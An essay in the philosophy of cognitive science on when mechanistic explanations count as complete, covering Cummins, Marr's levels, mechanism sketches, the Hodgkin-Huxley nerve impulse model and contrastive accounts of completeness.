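# General mechanism and full detail: when an explanation in cognitive science is complete, and whether it can support forecasts of AI

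## What it is to explain a cognitive capacity

Cognitive scientists study what minds can do, such as seeing depth, recalling a word or following a sentence, and how they do it. Many of their explanations describe a mechanism, meaning the parts inside a person, an animal or a machine and how they work together. Since the late twentieth century, philosophers of science have argued about how much of a system such an explanation must describe. Some hold that a general account of how the system works can explain an ability completely, even if it omits most particulars. Others regard a general account as an outline that researchers still have to fill in. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because some people base forecasts of its progress on the premise that researchers already know how intelligence works in general.

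The claim "We know how memory works, only the details are missing" is unclear in three ways. "Memory" covers both holding a telephone number in mind for ten seconds and recalling last year's birthday party, and the two may well work differently. Knowing "how memory works" could mean knowing which brain regions take part in remembering, the order of the steps, or how children come to remember events at all. The missing "details" could be the exact number of receptors on a nerve cell, which perhaps hardly matters, or the step by which the brain finds one stored event among thousands, which would be a major gap. Whether the claim is true depends on what these terms mean, and philosophers have a small vocabulary for specifying that.

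### Capacities

An explanandum is the thing to be explained. In psychology it is usually a capacity, something a system can do under suitable conditions. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), treats capacities as complex dispositions, related to simple ones like solubility. To call salt soluble in water is to say that it would dissolve if put in water, other things being equal. Likewise, to say that a machine can multiply is to say that if given two numerals, it will return the numeral for their product. So a description of a capacity has to state the conditions that trigger it and what then happens. This takes one line for multiplication, but it is a serious research problem for the capacity to understand Chinese. A claim to have explained that capacity may therefore fail before anyone examines the mechanism, because it is unclear what is being explained.

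A capacity is different from the regularities that experimenters find when people exercise it, though the two are easy to confuse. Cummins illustrates the difference with two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. Both return the same answers, so both have the capacity to multiply. But the adding machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 times a number as 12 times that number, whereas the schoolbook machine takes about the same time for both, because its running time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. The slowdown is a side effect of how the adding machine works. Nobody would build a theory just to explain it, but it is very useful as evidence because it lets us tell which method a machine uses when the answers are the same.

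It is not always obvious which regularities are side effects. Cummins imagines another machine that multiplies, computes how long an adding machine would have taken, and delays its answers to match. This machine computes its timing, but an observer who saw only the outputs might struggle to notice. Psychologists had a similar dispute about mental imagery. The time people take to rotate or scan an imagined object might be a by-product of working on something picture-like in the head, or people might be estimating how long it would take to rotate or scan a real object.

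Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, suggest that psychologists who concentrate on effects may lose sight of the capacities they set out to explain. The warning applies to memory, where researchers have confirmed many effects, for instance that people retain material better when they spread their study over several sessions. A theory of memory should account for these effects, but a list of them does not explain how people remember.

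### Mechanisms and what belongs to them

Many philosophers of the life sciences now think that explaining a cognitive capacity means describing the mechanism responsible for it. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver gave a stricter definition, which required the parts and activities to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Later writers dropped the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once or only occasionally.

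Machamer and his co-authors illustrate the idea with signaling between nerve cells. One cell releases molecules of a neurotransmitter, which drift across the narrow space between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The parts are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, drifting and binding. The organization matters just as much, because the molecules would never arrive if the two cells were far apart. Machamer and his co-authors count it as a gap in the explanation if a scientist can name the stages but cannot say what activity leads from one to the next.

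Organization also distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand with a mantle clock. Swapping grains or stirring the pile doesn't change its mass, but the clock runs only if its parts are in the right places and move in the right order.

A supermarket cash register illustrates all of this. David Marr used the example in his book *Vision* (1982), for a purpose discussed below. The explanandum here is the register's capacity to work out what a customer owes. One can describe the register's role in the checkout, alongside the cashier, the goods and the customer, where the cashier enters the items and the register supplies the sum to pay. One can also describe its working parts, among them a scanner that reads bar codes, a memory that holds the prices, a circuit that adds and a display that shows the total. Or one can take a single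 part, such as the adding circuit, and describe its transistors and how they switch. Each step goes from a whole to its parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of mechanisms, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a part of that thing and its activity contributes to what the whole does. Level in this sense depends little on size, and it does not put every transistor in the world at the same level.

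Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the capacity being explained. A cash register's drawer is in the same casing as the adding circuit, but it isn't part of the mechanism for computing the total because it doesn't contribute to the computation. It is part of the mechanism for taking payment and giving change.

A factor is a difference-maker if changing it would change the explanandum. Cutting the connection that carries a digit from one column to the next in the adding circuit would make the totals wrong whenever a column exceeds nine, so the connection makes a difference. Repainting the casing would leave the totals unchanged. This test also helps distinguish causes from signs. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring one. A factor can also make a difference to one explanandum but not to a closely related one. If the register's transistors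 switched half as fast, it would show the same totals, only later, so transistor speed helps explain how long customers wait but is not needed to explain what they pay.

Many philosophers want a two-way test for whether something is a component of a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one such test, called mutual manipulability. Under this test, there is good reason to call something a component if intervening on it can change the behaviour of the whole and intervening on the whole can change it. For example, disabling the price memory spoils the total, and ringing up an item activates the memory. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter have argued that the proposal is incoherent, and other philosophers have offered rival accounts of what makes a part a component. All sides agree that an explanation needs some way to distinguish the components from things that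 merely happen to be in the box.

### How a capacity arose and how it works

"How does memory work?" and "How did memory come about?" are different questions that are easy to confuse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. Asking how children develop the capacity to recall episodes calls for an etiological explanation, which traces the capacity's causal history. Relevant factors might include the growth of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, and factors outside the child's head, such as how parents and children interact. Asking how human beings encode episodes calls for a constitutive explanation, which accounts for the capacity as it now exists by the parts inside the system and their organization. A researcher might begin by dividing episodic memory into encoding,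 storage and retrieval, then find that the brain encodes the order of events differently from their location, and so have to divide encoding further.

Etiological and constitutive explanations have different standards. When a heated balloon expands, the etiological explanation is that somebody heated it. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and hit the wall of the balloon with more total force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an etiological explanation can succeed by naming one prominent difference-maker. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if the speaker doesn't know what smoke does to a cell. A constitutive explanation, however, has to reveal something of what goes on inside.

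Answering one question therefore does not guarantee answering the other. A developmental psychologist could find out which experiences children need to be able to recall episodes and still not know how a brain records one. A neuroscientist could trace each step by which an adult brain records an episode and be able to say little about how the brain developed that ability. Either might sincerely say that we know how memory works.

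### Marr's three levels

Marr used the cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information. The first, which he called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for them in two piles should come to the same amount as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition mathematically. The second level covers how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes to get the result. A register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries. The third level covers the hardware that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow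 the same steps as the register on quite different hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so a phenomenon may need explaining at just one or two of them. The afterimage that follows a look at a bright bulb is mostly a matter of hardware. The drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations needs more, since few people would accept an explanation that left out the two ways of seeing the drawing as a solid.

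Both schemes apply to the cash register and both have three levels, but the levels are of different kinds. Going down a level in a mechanism means moving from a whole to one of its parts, while going down a level in Marr's scheme means asking another question about the same thing. For example, the adding circuit is a part of the register, but the procedure of adding and carrying is not a part of anything. We can also ask all of Marr's questions about the adding circuit alone or about the whole checkout. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, draw this distinction by calling Marr's levels "levels of analysis" and those of parts and wholes "levels of organization".

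Philosophers disagree about how much the computational level explains. On a common reading, it only states what needs explaining, and the explanation comes from the lower levels. Bechtel and Shagrir think this neglects Marr's "why", the reason a system computes what it does. Their example is a network in the brainstem that converts signals for eye velocity into signals for where the eyes should be by integration, that is, by summing velocity over time. The position of a real eye is related to its velocity in the same way, which is why integration, and not some other operation, gets the eyes to the right place. Studying the network alone would not reveal that reason. Their reading seems better for cases like this, where the fit between the computation and the world can be spelled out. It is less clear what the corresponding fit would be for memory.

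### Two intuitions about detail

Intuitively, the more one knows about a mechanism, the better one can explain what it does. Someone who knows that a cash register carries digits between columns understands its totals better than someone who knows only that it "processes" prices. Marr's work on depth perception supports this intuition. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. They then proposed a second procedure, which fared better. Both procedures were based on the same theory of what the brain has to compute, so that theory alone could not have told them how people see depth. Marr also wrote that one must understand a device at all three levels before claiming to understand it completely.

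The other intuition is that a good explanation leaves most things out. Neither the register's serial number nor the position of every electron in its circuits helps explain its totals. Marr can be cited for this intuition too. He pointed out that physicists describe a bottle of gas by its temperature, pressure and density, without an equation for each particle. He also compared trying to understand perception by studying only nerve cells to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

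The two intuitions do not conflict over serial numbers and carried digits, but they do over facts that make only a small difference to a capacity and facts whose relevance to it nobody has yet worked out. The brain has many of both. If more knowledge always explains more, then someone who says that only the details of memory are missing has admitted that their explanation is incomplete. It may be what philosophers call a mechanism sketch, a description with gaps where working parts should be. But if a good explanation omits whatever makes no difference, the same explanation may be complete, provided that the missing details make no difference to how people remember.

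## Sketches, schemas and finished explanations

Carl Hempel introduced the term "explanation sketch" in a 1942 essay on how historians explain events, long before philosophers wrote about mechanisms. In his view, a full explanation deduces an event from general laws and a statement of the conditions beforehand, and historians almost never give one. They might say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought and sandstorms had made their lives precarious and California looked better. This explanation relies on a general law about when populations migrate, but historians leave the law unstated. Such a sketch indicates roughly which laws and conditions matter, and researchers have to fill it out. Hempel counted a vague account as a sketch only if it pointed researchers towards the evidence that would complete it.

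Hempel's full explanation is an argument that someone could write down. Peter Railton later described an ideal explanatory text, which nobody produces in practice, containing all the information relevant to what is being explained. Scientists explain by conveying parts of it. Craver applied the idea to mechanisms in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). An ideally complete description of a mechanism would include all the parts, properties, activities and organization relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver concedes that such a description would be too unwieldy to make predictions with and would enlighten nobody, since people cannot keep track of that much at once.

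Machamer, Darden and Craver had already named two kinds of description that fall short of this ideal. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that researchers can fill in with known parts and activities. "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" is a schema, because a biologist can replace each "makes" with an account of particular molecules and reactions. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. The difference depends partly on what the field knows, so the same sentence can be a sketch in one decade and a schema in the next. Someone who says that only the details of memory are missing may mean details that they left out or details that nobody has.

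In his later work Craver placed these descriptions on a single scale, with sketches at one end, ideally complete descriptions at the other and schemas in between. Weiskopf (2011) objects in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that this scale doesn't distinguish descriptions that lack detail from descriptions that are wrong. An anatomist who divides the hippocampus into three regions, ignoring its many cell types and layers, has described it coarsely but correctly. But if the anatomist omits a region that contributes to what the hippocampus does, the description is wrong about how the hippocampus works, however detailed it is about the other regions.

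### Filler words

Some gaps are easy to see because the scientist has drawn a box with a question mark in it, but others are hard to see because the scientist has used a word that indicates only that something happens at a certain stage, not what happens. Craver calls such words filler terms, and his examples include "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent".

The sentence "The hippocampus encodes an event, and the brain later retrieves it" has the form of a mechanism, with a part, two activities and an order. But if all we can say about encoding is that it is whatever the hippocampus does that lets a person recall the event later, the sentence means only that people can recall events because something in them makes recall possible, which we already knew. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, compare explanations of this kind to saying that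 a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

The remedy is to try to replace the word with what it stands for. This works for "DNA codes for proteins", since a biologist can say that each group of three bases specifies an amino acid, so Craver regards "coding" as harmless in genetics. Even a word that sounds more physical than "encode" can be doubtful. Some neuroscientists think that the brain stores its expectations about the world in the "tuning" of cells in the sensory cortex, meaning which stimuli the cells respond to most. Siegel and Craver see this as a step towards a mechanism, but they leave open whether "tuning" is more than a placeholder for one.

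Diagrams can hide gaps too. An arrow between two boxes looks the same whether it stands for a well-understood reaction or for nothing anyone could describe. Craver reports that neuroscientists sometimes dismiss people who draw such diagrams as "boxologists".

### Are functional analyses sketches?

Psychologists often use box-and-arrow diagrams, so the status of their explanations depends on how we regard this practice. The standard account comes from Cummins, who proposed in 1975 that scientists often explain a complex capacity by functional analysis. They break the capacity into simpler ones, organized so that exercising those in the right order amounts to exercising the complex one. A child's capacity to divide, for example, breaks down into capacities to copy numerals, multiply, add and so on. These are all capacities of the whole child, and the analysis does not mention any part of the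 brain.

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued that this is an incomplete version of what neuroscientists do. Their argument has two premises and a definition:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. A mechanism sketch is, by definition, an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
4. Therefore, psychologists' explanations of capacities are mechanistic explanations, though incomplete ones.

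Most philosophers of psychology accepted the first premise at the time, so the argument depends on the second. Piccinini and Craver supported it by asking what has the simpler capacities. Following a recipe involves reading and recognizing ingredients. If these are real steps and not arbitrary slices of the cook's behaviour, then some part of the cook, or some arrangement of parts, must carry them out. A correct functional analysis therefore describes what the parts do but leaves out their structure. Once researchers supply that structure, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

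I think the weak point is the inference from "every step needs a part" to "an analysis that names no parts is incomplete". Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, observes that critics do not dispute that activities and the things that perform them depend on each other, but deny that an explanation has to describe both. Bantegnie, in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, objects that Piccinini and Craver's reasons concern how psychologists ought to support their theories, while the premise is about what functional analyses are. Bantegnie suggests looking at the historical record instead. If psychologists have over time replaced the functional terms in their explanations with terms for neural structures, that would be evidence that the earlier explanations were sketches.

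Weiskopf rejects the second premise. His examples are working models from cognitive psychology, including John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognize objects. The model takes a line drawing and finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. From these it works out which simple solids, such as blocks, cones and cylinders, make up the object. It then works out how the solids are arranged and compares the result with what it has stored. Like people, it copes well when the image is resized, moved or mirrored, but does worse when the image is rotated on the page.

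The stages of the model may not match regions of the brain. For example, the brain may not have separate maps for corners and symmetry. The model's units fire in step to mark which features go together, and the links that synchronize them work at infinite speed, which its designers knew was unrealistic. Distant brain regions do seem to synchronize their activity, so something in the brain does the job of these links, but not infinitely fast fibres. Another of Weiskopf's examples is ALCOVE, a model that classifies a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. A "gate" adjusts how much each feature counts, so that colour might matter more than shape in one task and less in another. For the model to be right, attention has to affect classification in this way, but the effect need not occur at any particular place in the brain.

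Weiskopf argues that such models meet the ordinary standards for explanations. Experimenters can confirm or refute them, and can use them to answer questions about what would happen if conditions were different. The models can be coarse or detailed, and they can have gaps. Hummel and Biederman, for example, admitted that they had no account of how the visual system finds axes of symmetry, and they entered those values by hand. Anyone would count this as a gap, but a functional account of how people find symmetry could fill it without mentioning neurons. On Weiskopf's view, a model with no such gaps left would be complete as a functional model.

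Mechanists reply that their view is less strict than this. Povich, who defends the mechanist side, agrees with Weiskopf that explanations should let us answer what-if questions and control the system, but disagrees about which models do so. According to Siegel and Craver, an explanation of how a capacity works has to reveal something about the underlying mechanism, but need not reveal everything. They discuss network models that retrieve a whole memory from a partial cue. If such a model captures how the brain organizes retrieval, it explains retrieval to some degree, even if it leaves out particular cells. If it only reproduces the inputs and outputs, it redescribes what people can do.

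They also ask what a model is supposed to explain. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, can be part of an etiological explanation of why a heated balloon expanded. But it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because that is the regularity the law describes.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "part". If a pattern of activity spread over half the cortex counts as a part, most of Weiskopf's models describe mechanisms. He thinks the notion of a mechanism would then have little content, since the spatial arrangement of parts was meant to be one of its distinctive features. Another disagreement doesn't depend on the word. Craver holds that a functional explanation always lets us answer fewer what-if questions than one that adds the state of the underlying mechanism.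 This seems right to me. We can use ALCOVE to predict what happens when attention shifts from colour to shape, but not what happens when a stroke damages a particular brain region. The model may still be enough to answer the questions it was built for.

A memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Lawrence Shapiro brought into the debate, illustrates the point. Sternberg showed people a short list of numbers, waited, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. As Rumana describes the result, people took equally long to answer whether it had been or not. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would have answered faster, on average, when there was one. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains why the two response times were equal, and it is hard to see what knowing where in the brain the search happens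 would add.

Rumana defends a version of Piccinini and Craver's argument but concedes this case. She limits the argument to explanations that aim to cover everything that made a difference to a single episode of behaviour. The physical parts are plainly relevant to such an explanation, but the limited argument no longer covers many of the questions that psychologists ask.

### The nerve impulse

The main test case for all this comes from physiology, where there are equations to look at. When a nerve cell is at rest, its inside is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage jumps to about +35 millivolts, falls to below its resting value and then recovers, and for a short while the cell is harder to excite. Sodium and potassium ions produce these changes by crossing the cell's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation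 for the current across the membrane of the squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

Here I is the total current across the membrane, and V is the voltage across it, measured from its resting value. The right-hand side adds up four currents:

- **C_M dV/dt** is the current that charges or discharges the membrane itself. The membrane holds opposite charges on its two faces, as a capacitor does. C_M measures how much charge it holds per volt, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing.
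- **G_K n⁴ (V − V_K)** is the potassium current. V_K is the voltage at which the electrical force on potassium ions exactly balances their tendency to diffuse, so that there is no net flow. The further V is from V_K, the harder the ions are driven. G_K is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium, that is, how easily it lets potassium through when it is most permeable. The factor n⁴ is the fraction of that maximum available at the moment.
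- **G_Na m³h (V − V_Na)** is the sodium current, which has the same form. Its fraction is m³h.
- **G_l (V − V_l)** is a small "leakage" current that other ions carry. Its conductance stays constant.

The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. The rule for n is dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β are functions of the voltage, and m and h follow rules of the same form. When the voltage rises far enough, m grows quickly, so sodium rushes in and drives the voltage higher. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n, which grows more slowly than m, lets potassium out, so the voltage comes back down.

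Hodgkin and Huxley measured currents, rather than n, m and h themselves, using a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and records the current needed to keep it there. While the voltage is constant, dV/dt is zero and the first term vanishes, so the whole current comes from ions. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by changing the amount of sodium outside the axon, and worked out how each conductance rises and falls over time at different voltages. They then chose the powers of n and m, and the formulas for the rates, to fit these curves. They could have described the sodium conductance with one variable, but found the curves easier to fit with two.

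Next they used the equations to calculate, for an unclamped axon, the shape and height of the impulse, the stimulus needed to trigger it, its speed along the axon and the period of reduced excitability afterwards. This is much more impressive than fitting a curve to impulses, because they had fitted the equations to data from axons whose voltage they held constant.

Yet Hodgkin and Huxley said they did not know how the membrane changes its permeability. They pictured sodium passing when three "activating" particles have moved into place and no "inactivating" particle is blocking the way, so that m³h is the probability that all four conditions hold at once. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the electrical behaviour just as well. They added that "details of the mechanism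 will probably not be settled for some time".

Craver takes Hodgkin and Huxley at their word and calls their equations for n, m and h a phenomenal model, one that describes how the conductances change without identifying what changes them. He compares the equations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predict where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. He adds that an equation does not show which of its variables are causes. A pendulum's length determines its period and not the reverse, but we can solve the formula that relates them for either one. Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew more than they put in the equations. They knew that ions flow towards their equilibrium, that this flow is the current, and that changes in permeability start it. Together with the equations, this knowledge amounts to a mechanism sketch, which partly explains the impulse.

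Researchers filled the gap over the following decades. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates, which they called channels. Hille recalls that at scientific meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent colleagues would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. They were in effect insisting that it was a filler term. Biochemists have since isolated the channels and worked out their composition. In the textbook account, a change in voltage rotates a charged section of the sodium channel, which opens the pore, and a ball on the end of a protein chain later plugs it. Craver holds that only such discoveries turned the model of the impulse into an explanation.

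Weiskopf also classes the Hodgkin-Huxley equation as phenomenal, although he notes that it correctly predicts some effects of altered conditions. The main defence of the equation as an explanation is Arnon Levy's *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). Levy argues that the model deliberately leaves out molecular structure. It explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events in the membrane, and for that purpose their number and timing matter, not which molecules are involved. If some other device opened and closed at the same rates and let the same ions through, the impulse would look the same.

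I am not sure "deliberately" is historically accurate. Hodgkin later recalled that he and Huxley had tried to fit a particular molecular mechanism, found that it failed, realized that electrical measurements could reveal little about molecules, and "settled for the more pedestrian aim" of finding suitable equations. So at first they left the molecules out because they had no choice. But this does not count against Levy's main claim, since whether an explanation needs a detail does not depend on why someone left it out.

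Whether an omission is a gap or an abstraction depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. It is a gap if we need the missing item to answer that question, and an abstraction if we do not. For example, the voltage falls back after its peak because the sodium conductance shuts off while the potassium conductance is still rising. We can explain this without the structure of the channels, so leaving it out is an abstraction. But if we ask why the membrane lets more sodium through when the voltage rises, the missing channel is a gap, because the equation for m describes the increase without explaining it. The poison tetrodotoxin illustrates both cases. If we set the sodium conductance to zero, the equations show that there will be no impulse, but to explain how the poison stops the sodium we need to know that there is a pore for it to block.

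By this test, Craver and Levy can both be right if they are answering different questions. Craver wants an explanation of every feature of the impulse, including the changes in permeability, and the 1952 model is a sketch of that explanation. The model is enough to answer Levy's question, which is how those changes add up to an impulse.

The test is easier to apply here than to memory. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the conductances, so they could calculate their consequences whatever the membrane was made of. A psychologist who says that the brain encodes events, and that only the details are missing, usually has no comparable quantity to calculate with, so it is hard to know whether the missing details affect how people remember until someone finds them.

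## When a mechanistic explanation counts as complete

Craver judged the 1952 model of the nerve impulse to be only a sketch because it leaves out the ion channels. Critics inferred that if such a successful model is only a sketch, mechanists must think that every added detail improves an explanation, and that an explanation is complete only when it describes everything about the mechanism. This thesis is called "more details are better". It would be awkward to hold, because scientists leave out most of what they know about a system and often think this improves the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, Arnon Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross among the critics.

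They had some grounds for the charge. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver wrote that good constitutive explanations describe "all and only" the components, activities, properties and organizational features relevant to the phenomenon. He also treated a model as deficient if it left out something relevant, even if it named the anatomical structures and the causal steps between them. In 2011 David Kaplan, a philosopher of neuroscience, wrote that a model explains better as the modeller adds more mechanistically relevant details, such as variables for further components. Stuart Glennan, another mechanist, called the statement that one cause produces one disease "the sketchiest of mechanism sketches".

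Taken literally, Craver and Kaplan praised only relevant details. But "relevant" excludes very little if the phenomenon has enough features. A nerve impulse has many measurable features, and most molecules in the membrane probably affect at least one of them slightly. So the critics misstated the thesis but were roughly right about how much a modeller would have to include.

Craver denies holding the thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points to his earlier concession about unwieldy descriptions and says that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. This does not fully answer the charge, since someone could believe that more detail is always better in principle but that people cannot cope with it. Other mechanists go further: Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction*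 that even ideally complete explanations typically abstract in several ways and do not require maximal detail. Miłkowski (2016) holds in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that only causally relevant detail belongs in an explanatory model. Both positions require a way to decide which details are relevant.

### Completeness for a contrast

Craver and Kaplan proposed a criterion for completeness in 2020. On their account, an explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than P′?", where P′ is a specified alternative, and need not cover every aspect of a phenomenon. A mechanism is "Salmon-complete" for P rather than P′ if it contains all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that contrast. In *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) call a factor constitutively relevant when it is part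 of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. The name honours Wesley Salmon, who distinguished constitutive from etiological explanation, although Siegel and Craver note that he never developed a working account of the constitutive kind.

Most real explanations are incomplete by this definition, so Craver and Kaplan also need a way to compare them. Other things being equal, a model that contains more of the details relevant to a contrast has more explanatory force for that contrast, while irrelevant details add none. A sparse model may be easier to use or teach, but Craver and Kaplan do not count these advantages as explanatory virtues. They also distinguish a single model from a field's knowledge of a mechanism. A scientist may be right to leave a relevant detail out of a particular model even though the field is better off knowing it.

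A toy model of word recall shows how the list of relevant factors changes with the contrast. Suppose someone reads the crossword clue "navigator's instrument" and, a second later, thinks of "sextant". In the model, reading the clue activates the word in memory. The activation rises quickly at first, then levels off towards a ceiling S, which depends on how strong the link is between the clue and the word. The word comes to mind when its activation passes a threshold θ. After t seconds the activation is

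S(1 − e^(−kt)),

where k is the rate at which activation approaches the ceiling. If S is greater than θ, the person recalls the word after

t = −(1/k) ln(1 − θ/S)

seconds. If S is less than θ, the word never comes to mind. Let θ be 60 and k be 1 per second. Then the word arrives after about one second if S is 95, after about three seconds if S is 63, and never if S is 50.

The person recalls the word, rather than failing to, because they have stored it and its link to the clue is strong enough to take it past the threshold. The exact strength is irrelevant, because 95 and 63 are both enough. The rate k is also irrelevant, because a higher rate only brings the word to mind sooner and cannot take a word with a ceiling of 50 past the threshold.

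Explaining why the person recalls the word in one second rather than three requires a different list of facts. The fact that they stored the word comes off the list, because it is true in either case, and the exact values of S, θ and k go on it. For example, tripling k would cut a three-second recall to about one second.

A third question is why they thought of "sextant" and not "compass". We can't answer this with the model, because it includes nothing about other words. We would have to add the link between the clue and "compass". If the two words had the same threshold and the same k, the one with the stronger link would come to mind first, and k would again be irrelevant. So a model can be complete for two contrasts but incomplete for a third.

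The lists also depend on the circumstances assumed in the question. If the person gives up after ten seconds, k can affect whether they recall the word. With S at 95, they would fail if k were below about 0.1.

Craver and Kaplan's proposal answers the original charge. A mechanist can now say why adding the value of k does not improve an explanation of why the person recalled the word at all. But under the proposal, it is not obvious whether receptors belong on the list. In a brain, the strength of a link presumably depends on many synapses, and each synapse depends on its receptors. Removing enough receptors would weaken the link until the person could no longer recall the word.

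### How far down to go

Philosophers call the question of when a mechanistic explanation has enough detail the stopping problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three descriptions of a gas. The first uses only thermodynamic quantities such as pressure and temperature. The second, from statistical mechanics, describes the gas as a collection of moving molecules. The third adds the exact forces between the molecules. Mechanists generally consider the second a better explanation than the first, but do not think the third is required. The difficulty is finding a standard of completeness that justifies both judgments.

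Suppose something is relevant if varying it would change any feature of the gas. Then the forces between molecules are relevant, and so are quantum-mechanical facts about the atoms. But if we relax the norm enough to leave those out, we need a reason to still include the molecules, since the gas law already relates pressure to temperature without reference to them.

Specifying a contrast helps us decide which details an explanation needs. Suppose we ask why the pressure in a sealed container rises, rather than staying the same, when someone heats the gas. As with the heated balloon, the gas law only restates this regularity, and the motion of the molecules explains it. We can leave out the exact forces between molecules because, in an ordinary gas, they affect how much the pressure rises but not whether it does. They become relevant if we ask why the pressure of a dense gas is slightly below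 what the ideal gas law predicts, rather than equal to it, since the molecules' attraction to one another is part of the answer.

Yet the contrast alone does not determine which factors are difference-makers. Molecules bounce off the walls only because atoms repel one another at short range. Without these forces there would be no pressure to rise, but if they were slightly different, the pressure would still rise. So whether the forces count as difference-makers depends on which changes we consider, and "rises rather than stays the same" does not specify which. The same problem arises for the receptors, since losing all of them would prevent recall but losing one would not.

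Elliott Sober would reject the assumption that we need to stop. In a 1999 paper on reduction, he argued that lower-level details provide objectively better explanations. He gave three reasons:

- We can always add lower-level details without making an explanation worse. At most, it then "explains too much".
- The lower-level details do the work of producing the higher-level phenomenon.
- Physics is causally complete, meaning roughly that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Sober infers that physics has a kind of "explanatory completeness" that no other science has.

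One reply uses Sober's own example, that smoking causes lung cancer. Sober thinks that citing the various carcinogens in tobacco smoke explains the cancer more deeply than citing smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that any one carcinogen makes a difference to only a narrow subset of cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to all or most of them. That is why doctors who want to prevent lung cancer try to get people to stop smoking.

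This is a good reply if the question is why smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, but it is less effective against the argument from physics, which is about single events. The carcinogen that damaged a particular patient's cells may well be the better explanation of why that patient developed a tumour.

However, Sober's completeness is different from Salmon-completeness. A full physical description of the patient would include all the relevant factors, but also many irrelevant ones, which Craver and Kaplan's definition excludes. Someone would still have to choose a contrast and work out which physical facts made a difference to it. So even if physics is complete in Sober's sense, it does not follow that every explanation in biology or psychology is incomplete. Sober could reply that the irrelevant facts do no harm. That would defend long explanations, but it would not show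 that a shorter one had left out anything relevant.

### Where the contrast belongs

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel (2021) accept that completeness depends on a contrast, but argue that Craver and Kaplan put the contrast in the wrong place by treating the phenomenon itself as one. They raise three problems:

- **Odd ontology.** A mechanism is supposed to make up something that happens in the world, such as a person recalling a word. "Recalling it in one second rather than three" does not seem to be a further happening, and it is hard to see what its parts would be.
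- **Multiplication of mechanisms.** If every contrast is a separate phenomenon, each needs its own mechanism. The person doing the crossword would then have used at least three mechanisms to recall one word, and more whenever somebody thought of another question.
- **Ontic completeness.** A mechanism in the world has whatever parts it has, so it is odd to call it complete or incomplete. A description of it, however, can leave parts out.

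Kohár and Krickel propose putting the contrast in the question rather than in the phenomenon. One mechanism is responsible for the person's recalling a word, and we can ask several contrastive questions about it. A description is complete or incomplete relative to one of those questions. This deals with all three problems, and the only change needed is to reword the crossword example.

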